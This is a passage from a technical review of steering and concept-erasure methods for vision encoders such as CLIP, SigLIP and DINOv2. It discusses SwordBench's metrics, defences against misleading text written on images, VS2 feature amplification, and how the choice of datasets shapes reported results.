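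SITH was much less effective against other kinds of mistake. Gentile and colleagues used it to try to make violent or sexual queries return the matching safe item. The share of searches with that item in the first ten results rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. When they strengthened the terms relevant to a classification task and weakened the others, scores rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points on flowers, aircraft and textures.

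Zhao and colleagues' method could be applied to SigLIP unchanged, since it uses only final embeddings. SITH would need another way to name directions, because it compares each $v_i$ with text by passing it through CLIP's final normalisation and linear projection. SigLIP has a pooling head with an MLP there instead.

### Misleading text written on images

CLIP recognizes text in images, so writing "tiger" across a picture of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. To find the features responsible, Joseph and colleagues took pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and added a misleading word to each one. They had every picture both with and without text, which avoids the problem of the lipstick example. They used the same selection rule at CLIP's last layer, with $\tau = 1$. They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine above 0.2 with one already selected, which gave 495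 features, about 1% of the dictionary.

Their main competitor was Defense-Prefix, from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023). It leaves the image encoder unchanged and trains one extra token that goes before the class name in the text prompt. The table gives accuracy on three sets of attacked photographs.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
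| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Zeroing 495 features | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Zeroing the features helped on all three sets. The gain on the third was 25 points, far more than the strict rule achieved on CelebA or Waterbirds. Defense-Prefix was ahead on two of the three sets, and the lead on PAINT is only one point, although Joseph and colleagues describe their defence as beating the state of the art. Combining zeroing with Defense-Prefix was as good as or better than either alone, which makes sense because zeroing changes the image side and Defense-Prefix changes the text side.

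Both defences reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Zeroing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. In Azuma and Matsui's own tests, Defense-Prefix lowered average accuracy over ten ordinary datasets from 61.55% to 60.50%, but raised accuracy on real attacks from 46.82% to 63.11%. A later defence, *Dyslexify* (2025), suppresses the parts of CLIP that respond to written text and needs no gradient-descent training.

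### Amplifying features without labels

The corrections described so far require someone to know what is misleading the encoder. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that doesn't need this knowledge, called Visual Sparse Steering (VS2). It strengthens the features already active on an image, in the hope that they are the informative ones. The features come from TopK dictionaries that the team trained on CLIP's class token, using unlabelled images from each dataset.

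Let $h$ be the class token after the last layer and $\hat h = b + \sum_k a_k d_k$ its reconstruction. VS2 multiplies all the coefficients by $\gamma > 1$, takes the difference between the new reconstruction and the old one, and adds $\lambda$ times this difference to $h$. The constant $b$ cancels in the difference, so

$$h' = h + \lambda(\gamma - 1)\sum_k a_k d_k$$

A final step rescales $h'$ to the length of $h$. Now write $\alpha = \lambda(\gamma-1)$ and call the reconstruction error $r = \hat h - h$. The sum over features equals $\hat h - b$, which is $(h - b) + r$, and therefore

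$$h' = h + \alpha(h - b) + \alpha r$$

Training starts $b$ at the average of the activations, and Chatzoudis and colleagues treat it as approximately that average. VS2 therefore moves each image's activations away from the average, which exaggerates whatever is unusual about the image.

The table gives zero-shot accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32. CIFAR-100 contains very small photographs in 100 classes, CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

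| Input to the classifier | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.07% | 51.76% | 56.64% |
| Reconstruction | 58.22% | 48.08% | 36.33% |
| Reconstruction with amplified features | 62.69% | 49.41% | 39.49% |
| VS2 | 64.52% | 52.69% | 58.14% |

VS2's gains were modest, at 4.12, 1.08 and 1.84 points on ViT-B/16 and between 0.94 and 1.76 points on the larger ViT-L/14. An ensemble baseline, presumably an average over many prompt templates, reached 61.39% on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32, well above VS2. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, VS2 raised accuracy from 63.96% to 68.08% when it changed only the last layer, but lowered it to 59.36% when it changed the last three.

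Reconstruction usually hurts because it replaces $h$ with $h + r$, which passes the whole error to the classifier. If the dictionary misses a quarter of the variance, the error is typically half as long as the image's deviation from the average, $h - b$, since $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. VS2 keeps the original $h$, adds $\alpha r$, and stretches the deviation to $(1 + \alpha)(h - b)$. With the best settings on CIFAR-100, $\lambda = 2.1$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, $\alpha$ is 1.05 and the ratio of error to deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.26. Joseph and colleagues seem to have avoided the problem by keeping the error term, since zeroing random features often left their scores exactly the same.

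The formula also raises the question of whether VS2 needs a dictionary. If the reconstruction were perfect, $r$ would be zero and only the average $b$ would matter. Treat the steps after the edit as linear, and let $w$ be the direction that gives the score of a class. Dividing the new score by $1 + \alpha$, which doesn't affect the ranking, gives

$$w \cdot h - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, w \cdot b$$

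The correction subtracts from each class's score about half of what the average image scores for that class. Suppose a photograph of a man scores 0.24 for "man" and 0.25 for "boy", while the average image scores 0.20 and 0.23, respectively. The corrected scores are about 0.138 and 0.132, so the photograph is classified as "man". On CIFAR-100, accuracy on "man", which CLIP most often confused with "boy", rose from 53% to 74% after the correction.

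Chatzoudis and colleagues didn't test this subtraction, so their results can't separate the effect of the features from that of the average. Their table does suggest that moving a reconstruction further from $b$ may help by itself. Amplifying the features does only that, with the same relative error, and it raised accuracy on all three datasets.

VS2 can reduce accuracy when its dictionary doesn't fit the images. When Chatzoudis and colleagues trained a single dictionary on all three datasets, accuracy on CUB-200 fell from 51.76% to 48.81%. The dictionary's reconstruction error on CUB-200 was nearly twice the variance, which is worse than guessing the average every time. They therefore skip the edit on any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, which they set without labels. This restored accuracy to about its original level, but by leaving at least 98% of the images unedited.

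They also tested how much amplifying only the relevant features could improve accuracy. For each image, they used the encoder DINOv2 to retrieve its 50 nearest neighbours from the unlabelled training images. They then steered towards the features of the neighbours with the most common CLIP label and away from the features of the other neighbours. With ViT-B/32, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 61.07% to 77.11%. Doing the same with plain CLIP embeddings gave 77.22%, so the gain there came from the neighbours and the dictionary added nothing. On CUB-200 the dictionary did help, giving 52.81% compared with 47.89% for plain embeddings.

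## Does removing one concept leave the others intact?

Removing the concept of blond hair may also weaken the concepts of lipstick, age or gender. SwordBench, Zaigrajew and colleagues' benchmark of methods for finding directions, measures such side effects on SigLIP, CLIP and DINOv2. Its results suggest a trade-off, because the directions that remove a concept most completely often do the most harm to other concepts, while several of the least harmful ones leave much of the target concept in place.

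### AxBench and its limits

SwordBench has a forerunner for language models called AxBench. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, took 500 concepts and steered two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 towards each of them while the model answered everyday instructions. A second language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

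$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

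The linear classifier detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. This fits the earlier argument that a classifier's weights can differ from the direction in which a concept moves an activation.

Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because of how their features were chosen and named. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data for both steps and got scores close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in AxBench. Prompting still did better. They also found that the judge gave some texts a concept rating of 0 even though they matched the feature's label.

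AxBench only adds concepts, and a steered answer has no correct version to compare it with. It therefore can't measure whether removing a concept restores the output the model would have given if the input had never contained it, or count new errors on inputs without the concept. Both are possible with images, because a watermarked photograph of a cat has a known label and can be compared with the same photograph without the watermark.

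### Sixteen directions and one edit

Zaigrajew and colleagues used the 768-dimensional final embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14, DINOv2 ViT-B/14 and a model they call SigLIP ViT-B/16. The weights they list for the last model are those of the base SigLIP 2 at 224 pixels, so their "SigLIP" results, quoted under that name below, are evidence about SigLIP 2.

Nine of the sixteen methods find a direction in the embedding itself: SVM, logistic regression, difference of means, difference of medians, FastCAV, PatCAV, AurA, PCA and LAT. The other seven use a TopK sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, of which 64 are active on each image. For example, SAE-AurA applies AurA to the features, and S&PTopK builds a direction from a small selection of them.

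Every method then removes the concept by projection, which turns an embedding $h$ into $\bar h$. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose this edit because adding a direction requires a steering strength, and the best strength may differ between metrics. SwordBench then takes a small classifier trained on unedited embeddings and tests it on the same task with the edited ones. The classifier is either a single linear layer or a two-layer network, whichever did better on validation images. SwordBench therefore doesn't test zero-shot classification or use the text encoders of CLIP and SigLIP.

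### The five metrics

Detection AUC is the measure that AurA applies to single coordinates, here applied to an image's score along the whole direction:

$$\text{AUC}(v) = P(v \cdot h_+ > v \cdot h_-)$$

A value of 0.5 is chance. Maximum similarity (MS) is the highest cosine between a concept's direction $v_c$ and the direction of any other concept in the dataset:

$$\text{MS}(v_c) = \max_{j \ne c}\ v_c \cdot v_j$$

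A lower cosine between two concept directions is supposed to be better, but erasing $v$ and erasing $-v$ are the same edit, so opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones. SigLIP's difference-of-means directions for "land" and "water" backgrounds have a cosine of −0.82, which would count as excellent separation if the sign were kept. Zaigrajew and colleagues ignore the sign for that dataset.

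Cross-concept robustness (CCR) is the share of a concept's AUC that survives when the most damaging other concept is erased:

$$\text{CCR}(v_c) = \min_{j \ne c}\ \frac{\text{AUC}(v_c \mid h - (v_j \cdot h)\,v_j)}{\text{AUC}(v_c \mid h)}$$

One can see how it relates to MS by working out the new score of an image:

$$v_c \cdot \big(h - (v_j \cdot h)\,v_j\big) = v_c \cdot h - (v_c \cdot v_j)(v_j \cdot h)$$

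If the two directions are perpendicular, neither the score nor the AUC changes. If they are identical, every image scores zero and the AUC falls to 0.5, so a direction that started with an AUC of 0.81 would have a CCR of 0.5/0.81, or 0.62.

Collateral damage (CD) is the accuracy that the classifier loses on images without the concept:

$$\text{CD}(v) = \text{Acc}(h \mid \text{concept absent}) - \text{Acc}(\bar h \mid \text{concept absent})$$

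It is given below in percentage points. Steering disparity (SD) needs counterfactual pairs, and it is the share of the concept's harm that remains after the edit:

$$\text{SD}(v) = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{steered}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{marked}}}$$

Suppose the classifier gets 95% of clean photographs right, 70% after a watermark is added, and 92% after the watermark's direction is erased. The disparity is $(95 - 92)/(95 - 70) = 3/25 = 0.12$, so the edit has recovered 88% of the lost accuracy. A disparity of 1 means that the edit recovered none of it. If the edit instead lowered accuracy further, to a steered accuracy of 65%, the disparity would be 1.2.

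### Watermarks come out, noise and blur do not

The watermark test uses photographs of cats with "husky" written across them, or of goldfish with "church" written across them. All methods learned the watermark's direction from 500 counterfactual pairs. The table shows steering disparity, so lower values are better.

| Method | SigLIP, husky on cat | SigLIP, church on goldfish | CLIP, husky on cat | CLIP, church on goldfish |
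|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Difference of medians | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| AurA | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| SVM | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| S&PTopK | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| PCA | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

DINOv2 is missing because these watermarks didn't lower its accuracy at all, which would make the denominator zero. It was trained without captions and apparently doesn't respond to the text.

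The SigLIP columns are based on very few photographs. With 50 test images per class, SigLIP's accuracy drops of 16 points on cats and 12 on goldfish equal 8 cats and 6 goldfish. The cat results fit whole numbers of photographs, and the difference of means seems to have left one cat uncorrected in each of five runs, LAT one cat in two of the five, and the SVM about three cats per run. CLIP's drops equal 21 cats and 12 goldfish, so its results are more reliable. In all four columns, LAT beats the difference of means, which beats the SVM, and this order is more reliable than any single value.

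The watermark problem is also partly artificial. Zaigrajew and colleagues made the classifier sensitive to watermarks by training it on images that carried the name of their own class. The results show that one can erase a cue a classifier has learned to rely on, but not how often SigLIP would misread a watermark in ordinary use.

Almost every method failed on shot noise (random speckle) and glass blur. On SigLIP, LAT had disparities of 1.6 for noise and 1.5 for blur, while the other methods ranged from 0.93 to 1.1 for noise and from 0.81 to 1.0 for blur. The lowest of these, AurA's 0.81 for blur, still leaves about four fifths of the damage. On CLIP, PCA reduced the disparity for noise to 0.70, but all sixteen methods made blur worse.

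PCA's disparities for these corruptions on SigLIP are 0.93 and 0.91, so it undid less than a tenth of the harm. It may lead this part of the benchmark, but only because the other methods achieved so little. The paper's summary is much more favourable. It says PCA has optimal disparity on these corruptions, and the caption of the main SigLIP results says AurA and the difference of medians perform well on both watermarks and corruptions.

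The failure likely occurs because noise and blur destroy detail before the image reaches the encoder. Erasing the direction for "blurry" removes a sign that the picture is blurred, but it doesn't restore lost details, such as the whiskers that would have identified a cat. Detection wasn't the problem, since on SigLIP every method except LAT distinguished corrupted images from clean ones almost perfectly.

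### Why a good detector can be a poor eraser

Let $\delta$ be the average shift that a concept causes in the embedding, and $\theta$ the angle between this shift and the direction $v$. Erasing $v$ leaves

$$\delta - (v \cdot \delta)\,v, \qquad \text{which has length } \lVert\delta\rVert \sin\theta$$

Removal is sensitive to misalignment between the two. At a cosine of 0.9, 44% of the shift remains, and at 45 degrees 71% does. Detection is much less sensitive to misalignment, because AUC depends only on how the images rank along $v$.

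The difference of means has $\theta = 0$ by construction, so after the edit the images with and without the concept have the same average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of concept erasure in shared embeddings, cites the result that a concept is "linearly guarded" if and only if these averages are equal, meaning that no linear classifier can predict it better than one that ignores the embedding. A nonlinear classifier or a ranking may still recover the concept. For example, the scores −3, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0 have the same average, but the AUC between them is 0.75.

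Equal averages don't require the loss of everything along $v$, though. *LEACE* (2023), which derives the smallest edit that achieves them, shows that an ordinary projection is generally not it. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\ \delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the embeddings. LEACE moves each image along $\delta$, but by an amount that it reads off along a different direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. In the earlier example with two numbers, where $q$ is brightness and $p$ is brightness plus 1 for a watermark, the three edits give:

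| Image | Before | Projection, difference of means | Projection, SVM | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Bright, watermarked | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1) |
| Dark, clean | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −1) |
| Dark, watermarked | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −1) |

Both projections merge each watermarked image with its clean version. The difference-of-means projection also removes the brightness in $p$, while LEACE keeps the gap of 2 in $p$ between bright and dark images.

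LEACE also leaves the average embedding unchanged. Plain projection sets every image's component along $v$ to zero. If that component is typically large, projection can move all the embeddings into a region absent from the classifier's training data. Some of the damage SwordBench reports may come from this shift rather than from lost information. Zaigrajew and colleagues left LEACE out because estimating a covariance matrix for 768 coordinates takes far more images than the 500 per side they used. Their results therefore show how the directions perform under only one simple edit. A better edit might remove the target concept as thoroughly as the difference of means does while disturbing other concepts as little as the SVM does.

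### Celebrity faces and skin lesions

On CelebA, the classifier predicts whether a face is a man's. SwordBench erases each of the other 39 attributes in turn, such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses", and measures collateral damage on the faces that lack that attribute. The SigLIP averages are below.

| Method | AUC | MS | CCR | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&PTopK | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
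| SAE-AurA | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| AurA | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| SVM | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 1.27 |
| Difference of means | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 11.3 |
| Difference of medians | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 11.3 |
| LAT | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 25.1 |
| PCA | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 32.9 |

This is close to the reverse of the watermark results. LAT and the difference of means, which restored the most cats and goldfish, are among the most harmful here. S&PTopK does almost no harm, but it left about two thirds of the watermark's effect in place. AurA is the best compromise on SigLIP, with damage of 0.24 points and disparities of 0.11 and 0.49. The comparison isn't entirely fair to LAT, which had counterfactual pairs for the watermarks but only random pairs for the faces.

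The attributes in CelebA are entangled with gender, which explains much of the damage. In the training images, 99.96% of people with a moustache are men, while only about 39% of those without one are. If both sets are drawn at random, the difference of means for "moustache" includes about 60% of the average difference between men and women. For a linear classifier with weights $w_1$ for "man" and $w_2$ for "woman", erasing $v$ lowers the gap between the two scores by

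$$(v \cdot h)\ \big(v \cdot (w_1 - w_2)\big)$$

The second factor is large when the direction for "moustache" overlaps a lot with the direction for "man". An SVM can reduce this overlap, because gender doesn't help separate clean-shaven men from men with moustaches.

CCR comes closer to measuring whether other concepts survive, but its ratios understate the loss because an AUC of 0.5 is chance. SigLIP's SVM has an average AUC of 0.91 and a CCR of 0.94, so in the worst case its AUC falls to roughly 0.86. For the difference of means, the AUC falls from 0.86 to about 0.74, which is a third of its margin above chance. However, CCR uses the old direction to test detection after the edit, and a newly trained detector might still find the concept.

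The skin lesion test uses the ISIC dataset and covers four artefacts (dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers) that can mislead a classifier of benign and malignant lesions. On SigLIP, the damage was 1.67 points with the SVM and 7.70 with the difference of means. The uncertainty is large because there are only four concepts. Two standard errors are 2.31 points for the SVM and 10.6 for the difference of means, so neither result is clearly different from zero.

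### A perfect score for doing nothing

Collateral damage is a weak score in one basic respect, because an edit that changes nothing gets a perfect zero. So does an edit that removes a direction the classifier never uses, whether or not that direction is related to the concept.

The ISIC results show this. On SigLIP, the PCA and LAT directions each had an AUC of 0.49, so they detected the artefacts no better than chance. Yet their average damage was 1.91 points for PCA and 1.27 for LAT. LAT therefore scored better on damage than the SVM, which detected the same artefacts with an AUC of 0.89.

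On DINOv2, SAE-AurA does the least damage on CelebA, at 0.01 points. Its maximum similarity rounds to 1.00, so the direction for each attribute is almost identical to the direction for at least one other. Its CCR is 0.62 and its AUC is 0.81, which matches the case worked out above for two directions that coincide. An edit meant for one attribute must then be nearly the same as the edit meant for another, and neither edit has much effect on the classifier.

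Nearly identical directions can detect different concepts. Suppose the first number in every embedding is 10, whatever the image shows, and "smiling" changes the second number from −1 to 1. The direction (0.995, 0.1) ranks all smiling faces above all others, because the first number adds the same amount to every score. But erasing this direction only changes the difference between smiling and unsmiling faces from (0, 2) to about (−0.2, 1.98), so smiling can still be detected. A direction for "eyeglasses" with the same large first number and a small third one would have a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for "smiling". SAE-AurA's directions may share a large part like this, but Zaigrajew and colleagues don't test this explanation.

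Maximum similarity doesn't predict damage on its own, because nearly identical directions can also be very harmful. PCA on SigLIP has a maximum similarity of 0.98 and causes 32.9 points of damage, probably because the main axis of variation in celebrity faces is closely related to gender.

Averaging also hides some harm. For SAE-AurA on SigLIP's ISIC embeddings, the average damage is 0.43, with two standard errors of 4.28. Four positive numbers averaging 0.43 can't vary that much, so erasing some artefacts must have lowered accuracy while erasing others raised it, and these changes largely cancelled out.

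An edit that does nothing would score 1 on steering disparity, which would expose it, but this metric requires counterfactual pairs, and neither CelebA nor ISIC has them. The nearest thing to a test of benefit on real photographs uses pictures of animals whose backgrounds differ between training and test. Zaigrajew and colleagues erased all the background directions from CLIP's embeddings and trained a new classifier on the result. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points with AurA, 1.9 with the SVM and 1.4 with the difference of means, and fell by 1.8 with LAT. The gains are small, but an edit that changes nothing couldn't produce them. The paper doesn't report the same test on SigLIP.

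### Is SigLIP the best encoder to edit?

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that SigLIP is the best of the three encoders for detecting concepts and for avoiding collateral damage. They base this on rankings across methods, and individual methods don't always agree:

| | SigLIP | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, AUC of the SVM | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CelebA, damage with the SVM | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
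| CelebA, damage with the difference of means | 11.3 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| ISIC, AUC of the SVM | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| ISIC, damage with the SVM | 1.67 | 4.14 | 1.55 |
| ISIC, damage with the difference of means | 7.70 | 4.36 | 9.02 |

SigLIP leads in detection on CelebA. On ISIC, DINOv2 is the best encoder overall according to the paper's appendix, although SigLIP has the lowest damage. With the SVM, DINOv2 did less damage than SigLIP on both datasets. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so we can't attribute SigLIP's leads to the sigmoid loss.

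There is stronger evidence that SigLIP's embeddings store these attributes roughly linearly. On CelebA, the SVM and logistic regression matched two nonlinear detectors at an average AUC of 0.91, with no statistically significant differences. The paper makes the same claim for all three encoders, but its tests show significant differences in some comparisons for CLIP and DINOv2. For SigLIP on CelebA, finding these concepts is easier than removing them without also removing others.

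## How does the choice of images and classes shape the result?

On SigLIP embeddings, erasing the difference of means undid most of the harm from a watermark, but the same kind of edit lowered accuracy by 11 points on celebrity faces. How well a steering method appears to work therefore depends on which photographs the experimenter picks. It also depends on the class set, the list of answers the encoder can give, because a direction that looks precise among ten unrelated classes may look vague among a thousand similar ones.

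The table lists the main test sets. The first six rows describe the versions that Zaigrajew and colleagues used.

| Test set | Images | Classes or labels | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 162,770 training, 19,867 validation, 19,962 test | 40 yes/no attributes | Photographs of celebrities |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 training, 1,199 validation, 5,794 test | 2 kinds of bird, 2 backgrounds | Birds from CUB-200 pasted onto scenes from another collection |
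| CounterAnimal | 5,485 training, 610 validation, 4,679 test | 37 animals | Usual backgrounds in training, unusual ones in the test |
| ISIC | 1,822 training, 259 validation, 772 test | Benign or malignant, 8 artefacts | Photographs of skin lesions |
| ImageNet-W | 11,700 training, 1,300 validation, 500 test | 10 classes | A see-through word laid over a photograph |
| ImageNet-C | The same ten classes | 19 corruptions, 5 strengths | Noise, blur, fog and the like added to a photograph |
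| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million training, 50,000 validation | 1,000 classes | Photographs from the web |
| ImageNet-100 | A subset of ImageNet-1k | 100 classes | Photographs, with or without an added word |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 100 classes | Photographs of 32 × 32 pixels |
| CUB-200 | 5,994 training, 5,794 test | 200 bird species | Photographs with labelled attributes |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 training, 10,000 validation | 200 classes | Photographs of 64 × 64 pixels |
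| Open word list | Any | 5,000 words | No fixed task |

Two papers can report different overall accuracy for the same encoder on the same dataset if they test on different splits. The Waterbirds test split has equal numbers of each type of bird on land and on water, while in the training split 95% of the birds are on their usual background. An encoder that gets 90% of birds right on their usual background and 50% on the other one would have an overall accuracy of 70% on the test split and 88% on the training split. Zhao and colleagues, whose edit of OpenCLIP raised worst-group accuracy to 60.7%, list 4,795 images, which is the size of the training split. If they tested on it, their overall accuracy isn't comparable with that of papers that used the test split.

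### Concepts that come with something else

The Waterbirds training split contains 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. Landbirds make up 98% of the pictures with land and 15% of those with water. If an experimenter samples both backgrounds at random, the difference of means for "land" includes about 84% of the average difference between the two kinds of bird. Zaigrajew and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that random samples gave directions that followed the bird and not the background. They then compared landbirds only with landbirds, and waterbirds only with waterbirds. This solves the problem but leaves few examples, since the smaller group has only 184 pictures for "land" and 56 for "water".

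The two background labels are also opposites, so erasing "land" and erasing "water" are nearly the same edit. Yet with the SVM on SigLIP, the collateral damage is 11.6 points for "land" and 2.5 for "water". The first figure covers only pictures with water and the second only pictures with land, so much of the gap probably comes from the pictures rather than the directions. Zaigrajew and colleagues call the dataset low-quality and report results on it only in an appendix.

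CounterAnimal uses natural photographs, but its training images show each animal on a single type of background. After Zaigrajew and colleagues merged similar backgrounds, the "snow" group consisted of 111 Arctic foxes, 112 polar bears, 51 ptarmigans and 55 centipedes, which were there because the group also includes plain white backgrounds. Polar bears are white, as are Arctic foxes and ptarmigans in winter, so a direction for "snow" may well include white fur and feathers. To separate snow from white animals, an experimenter would need images such as a polar bear on grass, but no training photograph shows one.

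In ISIC, rulers appear in 81% of malignant training images and 31% of benign ones. The test set reverses this, with rulers in 8% of malignant images and 86% of benign ones. The reversal exposes a classifier that relies on rulers, but it also affects collateral damage, which counts only images without the artefact. Only 230 test images lack a ruler, and 141 of them (61%) are malignant, compared with about 6% of the training images without a ruler. The damage score for "ruler" therefore comes mostly from malignant images without a ruler, which were rare in training, and a single image changes the score by 0.4 points.

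ISIC's validation images overlap with its training images, so choosing a classifier by validation score would favour one that had memorised its training images. Zaigrajew and colleagues generally chose classifiers this way, but they avoided the overlap when scoring concept directions by using test images. ISIC also comes in five "trap sets" that are supposed to mislead a classifier to different degrees. Zaigrajew and colleagues found the five statistically similar and kept only the first.

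CelebA is much larger, but its 39 concepts aren't all independent tests, since four are hair colours and five describe facial hair or its absence. Overlap can also make two attributes seem more related than they are. For example, 85% of people with straight hair are labelled "no beard", but so are 83% of all people in the training images, so the two attributes are hardly related.

Zaigrajew and colleagues dropped one dataset, MetaShift, which groups images by the objects that appear together, such as cats with keyboards or dogs with shelves. They checked only its cats and dogs, and found many pictures that lacked the labelled animal, the labelled object or both. Their account of ImageNet-C has a smaller problem. They say they tested shot noise and Gaussian noise because only those two lowered accuracy consistently across encoders, but their results tables cover shot noise and glass blur.

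### Paired and unpaired training images

The images from which a method learns its direction matter as well as those in the test. For the two watermarks, Zaigrajew and colleagues tried three kinds of training set:

1. Counterfactual pairs from the class in the test, for example cats with and without the word "husky".
2. Counterfactual pairs from all ten classes. The paper's main results use this setting.
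3. Unpaired images from all ten classes, with the watermark on different photographs from the clean ones.

The table gives the steering disparity on SigLIP, the share of the watermark's harm that remains after the edit.

| Method | Cats: cat pairs | Cats: all pairs | Cats: unpaired | Goldfish: goldfish pairs | Goldfish: all pairs | Goldfish: unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.1 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 2.2 |
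| Difference of means | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| AurA | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SVM | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| PCA | 0.87 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.15 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

LAT goes from one of the best methods to one of the worst when the pairs are broken. Its disparity of 3.1 on cats means that accuracy after the edit is about 50 points lower than on clean photographs, although the watermark alone lowered it by only 16. LAT finds the main axis of the differences between images. If one image shows a pizza and the other a church, most of the difference concerns the subject, so erasing the axis removes the information used for classification. The same happened on CLIP, where LAT's disparity rose from 0.00 to 1.3 on cats and to 3.6 on goldfish.

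The difference of means hardly changed, as expected from its formula. AurA's scores are the same in all three settings, partly because the test is coarse. The watermark made SigLIP misclassify only about six more goldfish, so the score from a single run can change only in steps of about one sixth.

Logistic regression did much better when trained only on the tested class, probably because a classifier's weights tilt to cancel other sources of variation, and photographs of one class vary less. PCA also improved greatly on goldfish when fitted only to goldfish images, presumably because the watermark was then the largest difference among them. Pairing didn't help the two classifiers, and on CLIP both did slightly better without pairs for both watermarks.

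Training on the tested class requires knowing the class in advance, but in practice the encoder has to identify it. Results from the first setting are therefore optimistic for a photograph of unknown content. The settings with all ten classes are more realistic, and of those, only the third setting can be used when no clean copies exist.

The number of images a method needs also depends on the concept. The averaging methods settled after 50 to 100 images per side on watermarks, compared with about 300 on CelebA.

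A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders. VS2 amplifies the features active on each image. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested it with CLIP ViT-B/32 on nine image collections. They trained a separate dictionary for each collection, and a shared one on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet together. The table shows how many points VS2 added to zero-shot accuracy.

| Collection | Own dictionary | Shared dictionary |
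|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +3.45 | +3.56 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +1.50 | +3.09 |
| CUB-200 | +0.93 | −2.95 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | +2.42 | +1.19 |
| Flower102 | +1.11 | +0.41 |
| Food101 | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | +3.04 | −0.85 |
| SUN (scenes) | +3.01 | −6.01 |
| Aircraft | +2.82 | −6.30 |

The shared dictionary is better on the first two collections but worse on the other seven, so testing only the first two would make it look better overall. On four of the nine, CLIP is less accurate with it than with no steering.

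### Few classes make success easy

Very strong steering sends almost every image to the same class. A random direction does this too, so it will sometimes hit the intended class by luck. If the outcomes are spread evenly over $K$ classes, one random direction hits a named class with probability $1/K$, and at least one of $m$ directions does so with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^m$$

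| Classes | One random direction | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 88% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The last column matters because experimenters often try several layers, methods or features and report the best result. With ten classes, a single success among 20 attempts is very weak evidence that steering works.

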